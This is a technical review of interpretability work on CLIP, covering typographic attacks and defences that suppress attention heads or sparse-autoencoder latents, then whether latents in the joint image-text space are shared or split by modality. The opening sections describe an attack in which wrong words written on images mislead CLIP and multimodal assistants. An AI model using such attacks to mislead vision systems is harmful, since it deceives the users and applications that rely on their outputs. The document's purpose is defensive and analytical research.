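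Defense-Prefix, Azuma and Matsui's method, leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. It learns one vector, which works like an extra word placed before the class name in the caption. One loss term trains the vector to make CLIP choose the depicted object in attacked images, and a second keeps CLIP's predictions on clean images close to the original ones. Accuracy rose from 47% to 58% on RTA-100, from 43% to 72% on Materzyńska and colleagues' set, and from 50% to 64% on PAINT, while average accuracy on the ten ordinary datasets fell by 0.6 points.

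Defense-Prefix succeeds without changing the image embedding, which suggests that written words and depicted objects affect that embedding in at least somewhat different ways. If writing "mouse" on a picture moved the embedding exactly as adding a real mouse would, a dog labelled "mouse" and a mouse labelled "dog" could have the same embedding, and no change to the class names would help CLIP tell them apart. An SAE can separate words from objects only if they affect its input differently.

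### Suppressing latents for text

In *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues looked for the latents responsible. They used SAEs with 49,152 latents and, for this test, worked on the residual stream after the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. The method has four steps:

1. Take ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and make a copy with a typographic attack added to every picture.
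2. Compute each latent's average activation on both sets, and select the latents whose average is higher with the words by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\bar f_j(\text{with words})-\bar f_j(\text{without words})>\tau$$

3. Add every latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above $\lambda$ with the direction of any selected latent.
4. Set all of these latents to zero when CLIP processes a new image.

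After trying different values on validation data, they used $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.2 (an angle of 78 degrees), so the latents added in step 3 probably have something to do with text.

The table shows the share of attacked pictures that CLIP classified correctly.

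| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppressing the latents lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The gains are substantial on RTA-100 (about 60 pictures) and on Materzyńska and colleagues' set (about 43), but on PAINT the gain is only about four pictures, and the SAE beats Defense-Prefix by about one. Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance, but for the SAE alone that claim depends on its narrow lead on PAINT. Combining the two defences clearly helps only on Materzyńska and colleagues' set.

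These scores are not comparable with Azuma and Matsui's, because their undefended CLIP of the same size got 47% on RTA-100, compared with 66% here.

Joseph and colleagues also do not report what happens to typographic attacks when they suppress random latents or CLIP's own neurons instead, so it is unclear whether the latents work better here than neurons would. They reported both controls when they used similar suppression to stop CLIP from relying on hair colour or on the background behind a bird.

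### What the selection favours

The small loss on ImageNet shows that CLIP can recognise most objects without the 495 latents. But the selection would probably have missed latents that respond to both words and objects, so this result does not establish that the two have separate latents.

Suppose the added words are spread evenly over the 100 class names. If a latent has an activation of 2 on any picture with writing, its average rises by 2, which easily passes the threshold. A latent that responds only to the word "tiger" is active on about 1% of the pictures, so it would need an activation above 100 on them to raise its average by more than 1. The same is true of a latent that responds to both tigers and the word "tiger", because photographs of tigers activate it in both sets and the word adds only another 1% of pictures. Step 2 therefore mostly finds latents for writing in general, and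 latents for single words can be selected mainly through step 3.

Even so, latents for writing in general probably can't explain the whole gain. After the last layer, CLIP only rescales the CLS token and projects it into the joint space, so a latent that is equally active whatever the written word is would change each class name's score in the same way in every picture. If the same names appear sometimes as objects and sometimes as written words, removing such a latent would not systematically favour the object. The 495 latents therefore probably include some that distinguish between words, or at least between letters.

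### Heads that carry words to the CLS token

By the last layer, the written word has already affected the CLS token. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested where in the network this happens. They added wrong words to ImageNet-100 pictures and trained two linear classifiers on the CLS token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the network, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model tested.

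The steep rise follows a few unusual attention heads. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in each layer. To find these heads, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what fraction of the CLS token's attention to patches went to the text. If the CLS token gives 0.3 of its attention to text patches, 0.2 to other patches and the rest to itself, the head scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

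Dyslexify then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It sets a head's contribution to the CLS token to zero if this improves accuracy on attacked images, and stops before accuracy on clean images falls by a full point. This removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. The attack had lowered ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 74.4% to 46.9%, and removing the eight heads raised it to 66.8%.

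This is good evidence that a few heads carry information about words to the CLS token. It doesn't show where CLIP turns the shapes of letters into a word, because the classifiers used only the CLS token, and the patch tokens may already contain the word before these heads act. The results also fit those of Joseph and colleagues, whose method removes the information after it reaches the CLS token rather than on the way.

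Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that Dyslexify may be less effective in assistants such as LLaVA, because they rely on patch tokens, which Dyslexify does not change.

### Finding the heads without labels

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to find the heads. It trains a dictionary for each attention block in the last fifth of the network, with a separate encoder for every head. These dictionaries are transcoders, which predict a later vector instead of rebuilding their input. In this case, the vector is what the attention block adds to the residual stream.

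Each latent gets a Clarity Score, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it. This is much like the MonoSemanticity score without the activation weights. A latent for ducks scores high because it is active on similar pictures, while a latent for text scores low because it may be active on product labels, book covers and watermarks, which otherwise have little in common. A head counts as a text head if its latents' average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer. In those heads, the method makes the CLS token attend only to itself, so they no longer pass it information from the patches.

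The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five sizes of CLIP.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 63.7 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

Liu and colleagues left out Joseph and colleagues' method because they had no usable code for it, so there is no direct comparison between suppressing latents and suppressing heads.

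Unlike Joseph and colleagues, they included a random control: in each model, they suppressed 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. The average effect of the random sets on attacked images ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, depending on the model. The heads chosen by Clarity Score beat the best random set in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

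The choice of heads clearly matters, but the latents may not be necessary for finding the right ones. Liu and colleagues also ranked heads by a gradient measure that needs pictures with added text but no dictionary. In ViT-B/16, this ranking correlated with the heads' actual effects at 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the Clarity Score. In ViT-H/14, both correlations were 0.40. Finding the right heads is therefore weak evidence that the latents mean anything. The Clarity Score's main advantage is that it works on ordinary unlabelled photographs.

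The effect was small in assistants. Liu and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the image encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, then zeroed the output of the text heads for every token. Accuracy on questions about attacked images improved modestly for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and not at all for InternVL3.5. Zeroing one random set of heads instead worked about as well, except on the hardest images.

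### Single words or any writing?

CLIP's attention heads seem to detect writing whether or not it is readable. Liu and colleagues ranked the heads by a text-attribution score, which measures how far a latent's activation depends on the patches with text. When they replaced the added words with scrambled letters, the heads ranked in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, replacing the text with a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects about as well. Some "text heads" in that model may therefore respond only to the edges of the picture.

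Individual latents can be much more specific. In another test, Liu and colleagues added words from a 100-word list to 2,500 images. Of the latents in the last layer of ViT-B/16 that responded to text, 69% had the same word on at least five of their top ten images. With 100 words, that would almost never happen by chance. So CLIP has latents for particular words, or at least particular spellings.

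A latent for the word "tiger" could still be one that photographs of tigers also activate. Three sets of pictures would settle this:

| The latent responds to | Tigers, no writing | "Tiger" on unrelated pictures | Other words on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any writing | inactive | active | active |
| The word "tiger" | inactive | active | inactive |
| The word and the animal | active | active | inactive |

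Neither Joseph and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this test, so their results don't show whether any single latent responds to both a word and its object. The Clarity Score would be a poor way to find such a latent. CLIP gives a photograph of a tiger and a picture of the word "tiger" somewhat similar embeddings, so a shared latent would tend to score high and look like an ordinary object latent. Liu and colleagues found a related problem with latents for single words. The more a latent's top images shared one word, the higher its Clarity Score, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which wasn't trained on language, largely fixed this.

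The errors that remain after a defence might come from shared latents, but they might also have simpler causes, such as the added words covering part of the object. Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with a simpler defence that uses a text-detection program to find text and blurs it before CLIP receives the image. With blurring, ViT-B scored 68.5% on attacked ImageNet-100, only slightly above the 66.8% it scored with Dyslexify and well below its 74.4% on clean images. Little of this model's remaining loss therefore seems to come from reading the words. ViT-G scored 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with Dyslexify, so the words must still influence that model through heads that Dyslexify left in place.

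### The cost when reading is needed

A model that ignores writing is a bad choice for road signs, product labels or documents. Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability Dyslexify removes using IIIT5K, a set of word images for which CLIP has to pick the right word from a list. With the shorter of two lists, Dyslexify lowered ViT-L's accuracy from 66% to 36% and that of the largest model, ViT-bigG, from 75% to 54%. Across all models and both lists, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. The larger models still read about half the words, which is further evidence that the removed heads are not the only route by which written words reach the CLS token.

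Joseph and colleagues report only the loss on ImageNet, where reading rarely matters. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on reading to future work, but they offer an adaptive version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures. This reduces the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points. It is unlikely to help with reading, though, because a page of text would trigger the suppression.

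Defense-Prefix largely avoids the problem because it changes only the class names. The image embedding keeps whatever information CLIP extracted from the written words, and a user who needs the text can go back to the ordinary class names.

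## Do latents in CLIP's joint space respond to both images and captions?

CLIP processes captions with its text encoder and photographs, including any words in them, with its image encoder, so captions and photographs can share latents only in the joint embedding space. A dictionary for that space may have one latent for both photographs of tigers and captions about them, or a separate latent for each.

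In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this question in four models: CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, an autoregressive model (one that learns by predicting its input piece by piece). They computed 600,000 embeddings from COCO's images and captions and rescaled each to length 1. After comparing five ways of learning a dictionary, they chose BatchTopK SAEs, which reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

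### The modality score

The modality score measures how much of a latent's activation comes from images. If $\bar z_i^{\text{img}}$ is latent $i$'s average activation over all images and $\bar z_i^{\text{text}}$ its average over all captions, then

$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\bar z_i^{\text{img}}}{\bar z_i^{\text{img}}+\bar z_i^{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 0.3 on 4% of images and 0.4 on 1% of captions, and is inactive on the rest. Its average activation is 0.012 over all images and 0.004 over all captions, so its score is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.004) = 0.75. Scores range from 0 for a latent active only on captions to 1 for one active only on images.

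A latent can score 0.5 without representing the same concept in both modalities, for example if it is active on photographs of tigers and on captions about kitchens. A latent that does represent one concept in both modalities can still score far from 0.5, because captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. If a latent for the sky has an activation of 0.3 on 30% of images but only 3% of captions, it scores 0.91.

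In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call this a split dictionary and cite several other papers that report it. The split looks even sharper when Papadimitriou and colleagues weight each latent by its energy (its average activation over the dataset), because almost all the energy belongs to latents that are active on one modality.

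A few latents may be responsible for much of that second result. The decoder in Papadimitriou and colleagues' formula has no bias, so the latents alone must account for the modality gap. Suppose half the data are images, and one latent has an activation of 0.4 on every image and 0 on every caption. Its energy is 0.2. A latent for dogs with an activation of 0.3 on 3% of all images and captions has an energy of 0.009, so its weight in the histogram is about 1/22 as large.

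*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports latents of this kind. A few unimodal latents had very high energy and acted as biases for their modality, while most latents had moderate energy and were active on both modalities. The dictionaries used a penalty that encourages shared latents, so the proportions may not apply to ordinary SAEs. Even so, the weighted histogram is poor evidence that most *concepts* are unimodal. The unweighted histogram is better evidence, although it counts thousands of latents that are hardly ever active as much as the rest.

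### Which latents recur across training runs

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with 4,096 latents and a different random seed. They compared two SAEs at a time, pairing each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity between their decoder directions. Stability, the average similarity of these pairs, was 0.16 for all the latents but 0.92 for the 512 latents with the most energy in each run.

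Those 512 latents account for about 99% of the energy and most of the overall stability, since 512 pairs at 0.92 contribute 0.115 to an average over 4,096. The other 3,584 can average at most about 0.05, so the typical low-energy latent has no close counterpart in another run.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that some low-energy latents are still meaningful, including coherent ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. The high-energy latents are for more common things, such as "red" or "two women". Yaks are rare in COCO, so a yak latent does little to reduce the reconstruction error, and another training run may not learn one. A researcher testing whether CLIP represents yaks the same way in images and captions would therefore be relying on an unstable part of the dictionary.

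They also varied the training data in seven steps, from five images per caption to five captions per image. With more images, the SAE learned more image latents, and with more captions it learned more text latents, so the number of latents at each end of the unweighted histogram depends partly on the training mix. The high-energy latents stayed much the same across all seven mixes. They showed this with two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, in which similar high-energy latents appear in similar places, rather than with a stability score like the one for seeds.

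### Unimodal latents with neutral directions

If a latent is active only on images, its direction might point from the captions towards the images. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting the embeddings onto each latent's direction and measuring how accurately the projections separate images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

Many latents scored close to 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although many of the high-energy ones were near 1. In the results, many latents are nearly at right angles to the subspace that defines modality, although the abstract describes them as lying close to it. So some latents are active almost exclusively on one modality even though their directions barely distinguish the two.

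Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the activation function. A small difference between modalities in a latent's pre-activation (its value before TopK keeps only the largest) can decide whether the latent makes the cut. Take a photograph of a surfer and its caption, with $K=3$ and the following pre-activations:

| Latent | Photograph | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Person | 0.38 | 0.40 |
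| Surfboard | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Beach | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The wave, person and surfboard latents stay active on the photograph, while the wave, person and beach latents stay active on the caption. The surfboard latent's activation is 0.33 on the photograph and 0 on the caption, so its modality score on this pair is 1. The score would have been 0.33/0.60, or 0.55, if it were computed from the pre-activations.

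In a summary of their work, Papadimitriou and colleagues show a real latent that behaves like this. Its pre-activations for images and captions overlap heavily, but only captions exceed the cutoff.

A small constant shift can explain lopsided modality scores, but probably not all the scores near 0 and 1. Suppose a latent's pre-activations follow a bell curve in each modality, with the image curve higher by half a standard deviation. Using the pre-activation to classify inputs as images or captions would then be right about 60% of the time. If the latent's cutoff is three standard deviations above the caption average, it is active on 0.62% of images and 0.13% of captions, for a modality score of about 0.82. A score of 0.99 would require a shift of nearly two standard deviations, and the latent would then classify about 83% of inputs correctly, far above chance.

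The split can be more extreme if the difference occurs only on inputs related to the latent's concept. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 0.5 on banana captions, 0.3 on banana photographs, and about 0 on everything else. With a cutoff of 0.4, the latent is active only on captions. Its classification accuracy is still close to 0.5, because nearly all the inputs have nothing to do with bananas.

But this also makes accuracy near 0.5 weak evidence for Papadimitriou and colleagues' inference that a latent has a meaning shared by both modalities. A latent for exclamation marks in captions would be just as poor at separating images from captions in general, even though it has no visual counterpart. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe such unimodal latents for badly cropped images and for patterns of names in text.

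### Does one concept have two directions?

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose a different explanation, that CLIP itself gives a concept one direction in images and another in text. They trained separate SAEs on image and caption embeddings from COCO, then looked for pairs of latents, one from each SAE, whose activations correlate on matching images and captions. For a pair that responds to baseball, the correlation is 0.67, but the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions is only 0.58. For a pair that responds to policemen, the cosine similarity is 0.50.

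These pairs are not unusual. In CLIP and three other models, more highly correlated pairs tended to have more similar directions, but the directions still differed noticeably in most pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more.

Training an SAE on both modalities can then favor learning two latents for one concept. If the concept's two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the best single direction lies midway between them and misses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared length of each. For baseball, that is 21%. Two latents would miss nothing, so an SAE with spare latents reconstructs better by splitting the concept. This would happen even if both modalities had equal pre-activations and no latent was dropped at the cutoff.

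Some of the difference in direction may come from the SAEs rather than from CLIP. Retraining an SAE on the same embeddings changes many of its directions, as the stability results show. A useful control would be to train two SAEs on images alone with different seeds and measure how far apart their matched directions are. The two explanations are compatible. If a concept's image and text directions differ, a latent near the image direction will have lower pre-activations on captions and so be active on them less often.

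### The bridge score

If the latent for surfboards in photographs is separate from the one for surfboards in captions, there should be a way to find out that they belong together. The bridge score of Papadimitriou and colleagues does this for every pair of latents:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\times\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The bridge score of latents $i$ and $j$ is their co-activation times the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Co-activation is the product of latent $i$'s activation on an image and latent $j$'s activation on its caption, averaged over all matched pairs. Suppose that in only 20 of 1,000 matched pairs, a photograph activates one surfboard latent at 0.5 and its caption activates the other at 0.4. The co-activation is $20\times0.5\times0.4/1000=0.004$. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the bridge score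 is 0.0024.

In CLIP, a text latent for bananas has high bridge scores with visual latents for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas. Other high-scoring connections involve actions ("holding umbrella") and materials ("wooden"). Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the connections are often many-to-many. For example, a visual latent for surfboards connects to several text latents for related descriptions.

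The formula has a simple interpretation. If the decoder directions have length 1 and there is no bias, the dot product of a reconstructed image and a reconstructed caption is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\sum_{i,j}z_i^{\text{img}}z_j^{\text{text}}\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

The average of this quantity over matched pairs is the sum of all the bridge scores, so a pair of latents with a high score contributes a lot to the similarity between images and their captions.

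But CLIP has to make the right caption more similar to the image than the wrong ones, and a high score doesn't show that a pair of latents helps with this. For example, if one latent has an activation of 0.4 on every image, another has an activation of 0.4 on every caption, and their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.05, their bridge score is 0.008. That is more than three times the surfboard pair's score, yet these latents add the same amount to the similarity of every image with every caption, right or wrong. Subtracting the score for randomly shuffled image-caption pairs would reduce the constant latents' score to zero and leave the surfboard pair's score almost unchanged.

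A high bridge score also doesn't prove that two latents represent the same concept. A visual latent for grass and a text latent for baseball would often be active together, and their directions might be somewhat similar because CLIP learned from many captions about ball games on grass. The score can also miss real matches. Yaks are so rare that even a perfectly matched pair of yak latents would have a low score. The correlation that Lee and colleagues use is better at finding such matches because it doesn't depend on how common a concept is.

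The bridge score also does not measure whether any single latent is shared between images and captions, so Kaushik and colleagues propose a score for individual latents. It adapts the MonoSemanticity score to compare the images that activate a latent with the captions that activate it. A latent active on only one modality scores 0. A dictionary made up entirely of such latents could still have many high bridge scores.

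### Do bridges or shared latents connect the modalities?

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that pairs of unimodal latents support the alignment between images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead attribute it to latents that are active on both images and text. For matched images and captions, they divided the alignment that comes from shared latents by the alignment that comes from unimodal ones. They also removed the unimodal latents and measured the change in recall when searching for the matching image or caption. The table gives their results for SAEs trained without the penalty that encourages sharing.

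| Model | Shared ÷ unimodal | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 0.224 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 0.039 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 0.037 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 0.001 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 0.023 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 0.007 |

In the smaller CLIP model, unimodal latents contributed about three times as much to the alignment as shared ones, and removing the unimodal latents had a clear effect on recall, which fits the bridge account. In the other five models, removing them had little effect on recall, even in SigLIP2, where they contributed more than the shared latents. Those unimodal latents may raise the similarity scores of right and wrong captions alike, as the constant latents in the example above do.

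This is fairly good evidence that shared latents account for most of the link between images and captions in some ordinary dictionaries. But these SAEs choose their latents by matching pursuit rather than BatchTopK, and Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching pursuit increased the number of shared concepts. The same tests on the BatchTopK dictionaries might show a larger role for bridges.

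### How neurons differ from latents

A neuron in the joint embedding is rarely exactly zero, so it cannot be active on only one modality in the way a latent can. It can still have larger values for one modality than for the other. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, measure this with the Modality Dominance Score, an average over $M$ matched image-caption pairs:

$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|z_m^{\text{img}}|}{|z_m^{\text{img}}|+|z_m^{\text{text}}|}$$

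A neuron with a value of −0.03 on a photograph and 0.01 on its caption gets 0.75 for that pair. Unlike the modality score, this formula takes the ratio for each pair before averaging, so pairs with tiny activations count as much as pairs with large ones.

Yan and colleagues compared four systems on about 15,000 pairs:

- CLIP itself;
- DeCLIP, a version of CLIP that also learns by comparing images with images and texts with texts;
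- a TopK SAE on CLIP's embeddings, with 1,024 latents for 1,024 dimensions and $K=32$;
- a non-negative contrastive model, which adds a small network to CLIP and trains it to match images with captions using only outputs that are zero or positive.

CLIP's neurons had a range of scores, skewed towards images. Much of this may reflect the modality gap, the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which a small subset of neurons accounts for most of this gap. A neuron that is far from zero on every image will get a high score whatever the images show.

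The SAE had the most balanced distribution of the four, which seems to contradict the peaks at 0 and 1 that Papadimitriou and colleagues found. The difference may come from the formula. Only 32 of 1,024 latents are active on each input, so most latents are inactive on both the image and the caption, and their ratio is 0/0. The result then depends on how these cases are counted. If each counted as 0.5, a latent active on 3% of images and no captions would score 0.515 and look almost perfectly balanced.

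Yan and colleagues then sort the units into three groups. Units more than one standard deviation above the system's mean score are image-dominant, those more than one below are text-dominant, and the rest are cross-modal. Because the cutoffs are relative, a neuron at 0.56 counts as text-dominant if the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.03, although its values are usually larger for images. A completely split dictionary, with half its latents at 0 and half at 1, would have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so all its latents would fall within the cutoffs and count as cross-modal.

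Yan and colleagues tested whether the groups were meaningful by setting groups of neurons in a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, to zero and training classifiers on the remaining neurons. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Neurons removed | Classifying images | Classifying texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| 426 random | 75.7 | 69.4 |
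| 554 text-dominant | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| 554 random | 75.6 | 69.3 |

The differences go in the expected direction, but no group differs from a random one by more than a point. The group sizes are also odd because they leave only 44 of the 1,024 neurons as cross-modal, whereas Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal units as the majority.

Individual neurons labeled image-dominant or text-dominant often responded to the other modality too. One image-dominant neuron in CLIP responds to images with repeated patterns, and its top captions include one that mentions "tufted upholstery". A text-dominant neuron responds to captions about couples cuddling, while most of its top images contain a lot of red.

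Yan and colleagues also compared the 20 images and 20 captions that most activate each latent or neuron with random ones. On average, the similarity among a latent's top captions was 74% higher than among random captions, compared with 45% for neurons. For images, the figures were 17% and 11%. But two of a neuron's top images were more similar to each other than two random images 65% of the time, compared with 60% for latents.

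If the sorting works, text-dominant units should have more coherent captions than image-dominant units. Among CLIP's neurons, the text-dominant units' captions were slightly less coherent, by 2 percentage points on the similarity measure. They were more coherent by 15 points among the SAE's latents and by 21 points in the non-negative model. Image-dominant latents had more coherent images than text-dominant ones by only half a point in the SAE and by 4 points in the non-negative model. The score therefore identifies units specialised for text much better than units specialised for images in both sparse systems, and it identifies neither among CLIP's neurons.

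## Is the split between image and text latents a fact about CLIP or about the SAE?

An SAE trained on CLIP's joint space may learn one latent for surfboards in photographs and another for surfboards in captions. CLIP itself may have a separate surfboard direction for each modality, in which case an accurate dictionary needs both. Or CLIP may have a single direction that the SAE splits, either in training or through the cutoff on activations, as Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest.

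These explanations differ on how merging the two latents would affect reconstruction. If CLIP has one direction, a better training method should be able to merge them without making reconstruction worse. If CLIP has two, a merged latent has to lie somewhere between the two directions, and the SAE will reconstruct both images and captions less accurately.

### A theorem about split dictionaries

Kaushik and colleagues call a dictionary modality-split if no image embedding shares a latent with any text embedding when each is written as a sum of at most $K$ dictionary directions. Real dictionaries only come close to this. When they trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 8,192 latents on COCO, 5,364 of the latents were active on at least one image and at least one caption out of 10,000 pairs.

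Their theorem is about $n$ matched image-caption pairs whose embeddings all have length 1. It assumes that every pair has a cosine similarity above some positive number $c$, and that a modality-split dictionary of $p$ latents reconstructs every embedding exactly, with at most $K$ active latents per embedding and no negative activations. Under these assumptions, there is another dictionary, with $p+n$ latents, that also reconstructs every embedding exactly, with at most $K+1$ active latents per embedding. In this dictionary, every image shares at least one active latent with its caption.

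The proof handles one pair at a time. The similarity between an image and its caption is a weighted sum of the similarities between the image's active directions and the caption's. Because the total is positive, at least one image direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and one caption direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ must have a positive similarity $s$. The caption's direction then splits into a part along $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a part at right angles to it:

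$$\mathbf{d}_j = s\,\mathbf{d}_i+\sqrt{1-s^2}\;\mathbf{u}$$

Adding $\mathbf{u}$ to the dictionary lets the caption use $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}$ instead of $\mathbf{d}_j$.

Suppose a photograph activates only the latent with direction $(1,0)$ and its caption activates only the one with direction $(0.6,0.8)$, so they share no latents. The new dictionary replaces the caption's latent with one in direction $\mathbf{u}=(0,1)$, and the caption becomes 0.6 of the photograph's latent plus 0.8 of the new one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the caption perfectly, so we can't tell from reconstruction alone which is right. But the new dictionary still has a latent that is active only on the caption, and it accounts for 64% of the caption's squared length. This could equally be described as a concept with two directions.

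The theorem's dictionary has one extra latent for every pair, so the theorem is almost irrelevant to dictionaries of realistic size. Kaushik and colleagues trained their main SAEs, which have 8,192 latents, on a collection of captioned web images called CC3M. It had about 2.82 million usable pairs when Lee and colleagues downloaded it. For that many pairs, the theorem's dictionary would have about 345 times as many latents as Kaushik and colleagues' SAEs.

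With so many latents available, there is no need to start from a split dictionary. Each image-caption pair could have two latents of its own, one along the image's embedding and one along the part of the caption's embedding orthogonal to it. These $2n$ latents would give every pair a shared latent. They would do the same for photographs with the wrong captions, provided the mismatched embeddings had a positive similarity.

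The proof allows for a smaller dictionary, because $\mathbf{u}$ depends only on $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$. All the pairs that use the same two surfboard latents could share one addition. If a few thousand of these combinations covered the dataset, a few thousand extra latents would be enough, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also guarantees only a tiny overlap. If 32 latents are equally active on each image and caption, the dot product of the two lists of activations is guaranteed only to be at least $c/1024$.

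### Rewarding an SAE for sharing

The case for shared dictionaries of ordinary size therefore rests on experiments. Kaushik and colleagues train on matched pairs and add a group-sparse term to the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}=\sum_i\sqrt{(z_i^{\text{img}})^2+(z_i^{\text{text}})^2}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{img}}$ and $z_i^{\text{text}}$ are latent $i$'s activations on the image and its caption. If the image activates one latent at 0.3 and the caption activates a different one at 0.4, the term is $0.3+0.4=0.7$. If both activate the same latent, it is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, so training favours shared latents. Their SAE also has a separate bias for each modality, which can absorb the constant offset between images and captions.

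They combine this with shared masking. When training on CLIP, they block each latent with probability 0.2 before TopK is applied, and they block the same latents for an image and its caption, so TopK selects from the same remaining latents for both. Masking is also meant to reduce the number of dead latents, presumably because a latent that TopK rarely selects is sometimes selected when stronger ones are blocked, and so gets trained.

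To test whether images and captions use the same latents, they ran zero-shot classification on the latent activations instead of CLIP's embeddings. If the dictionary were fully split, every image would have zero similarity to every class name, and classification would be impossible. The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16 with 32 active latents. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

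| Input to the comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK latents | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| BatchTopK latents | 65.7 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
| Matryoshka latents | 58.7 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| Group-sparse latents | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| Group-sparse latents with masking | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
| CLIP embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

The group-sparse term accounts for most of the gain over TopK, and masking adds a little more. Another team trained and released the Matryoshka SAE, so the comparison with it is less direct. On ImageNet, the best latents get just over half of CLIP's accuracy. The gains were smaller for SigLIP2, where ImageNet accuracy rose from 45.1% to 48.1%.

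On COCO, the number of latents active on both modalities rose from 5,364 to 6,987 with the group-sparse term, and was 6,909 when masking was added. This count is lenient because it includes even a latent that is active on a thousand photographs and a single caption. The adapted MonoSemanticity score is more informative, because a latent active on photographs of tigers and captions about kitchens would score low. The group-sparse dictionaries had many more high-scoring latents than the ordinary one.

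The group-sparse latents are also easier to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in celebrity photographs, and found the seven latents whose directions contributed most to it. They named each latent after the word or phrase closest to its direction. With masked group-sparse training, the names included "blonde woman" and "britney spears", while the ordinary SAE's names included "cactus" and "heron". This is only one example, but it suggests that the direction of an image latent can be quite far from CLIP's text embedding for the same concept.

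### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. They define a latent's energy as its average *squared* activation, and assume that a concept shared by both modalities has the same energy in each:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_k^{\text{img}})^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(z_k^{\text{text}})^2\big]$$

This is questionable for real captions, which mention the sky much less often than photographs show it. Equal energy also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning, and neither does a modality score of 0.5.

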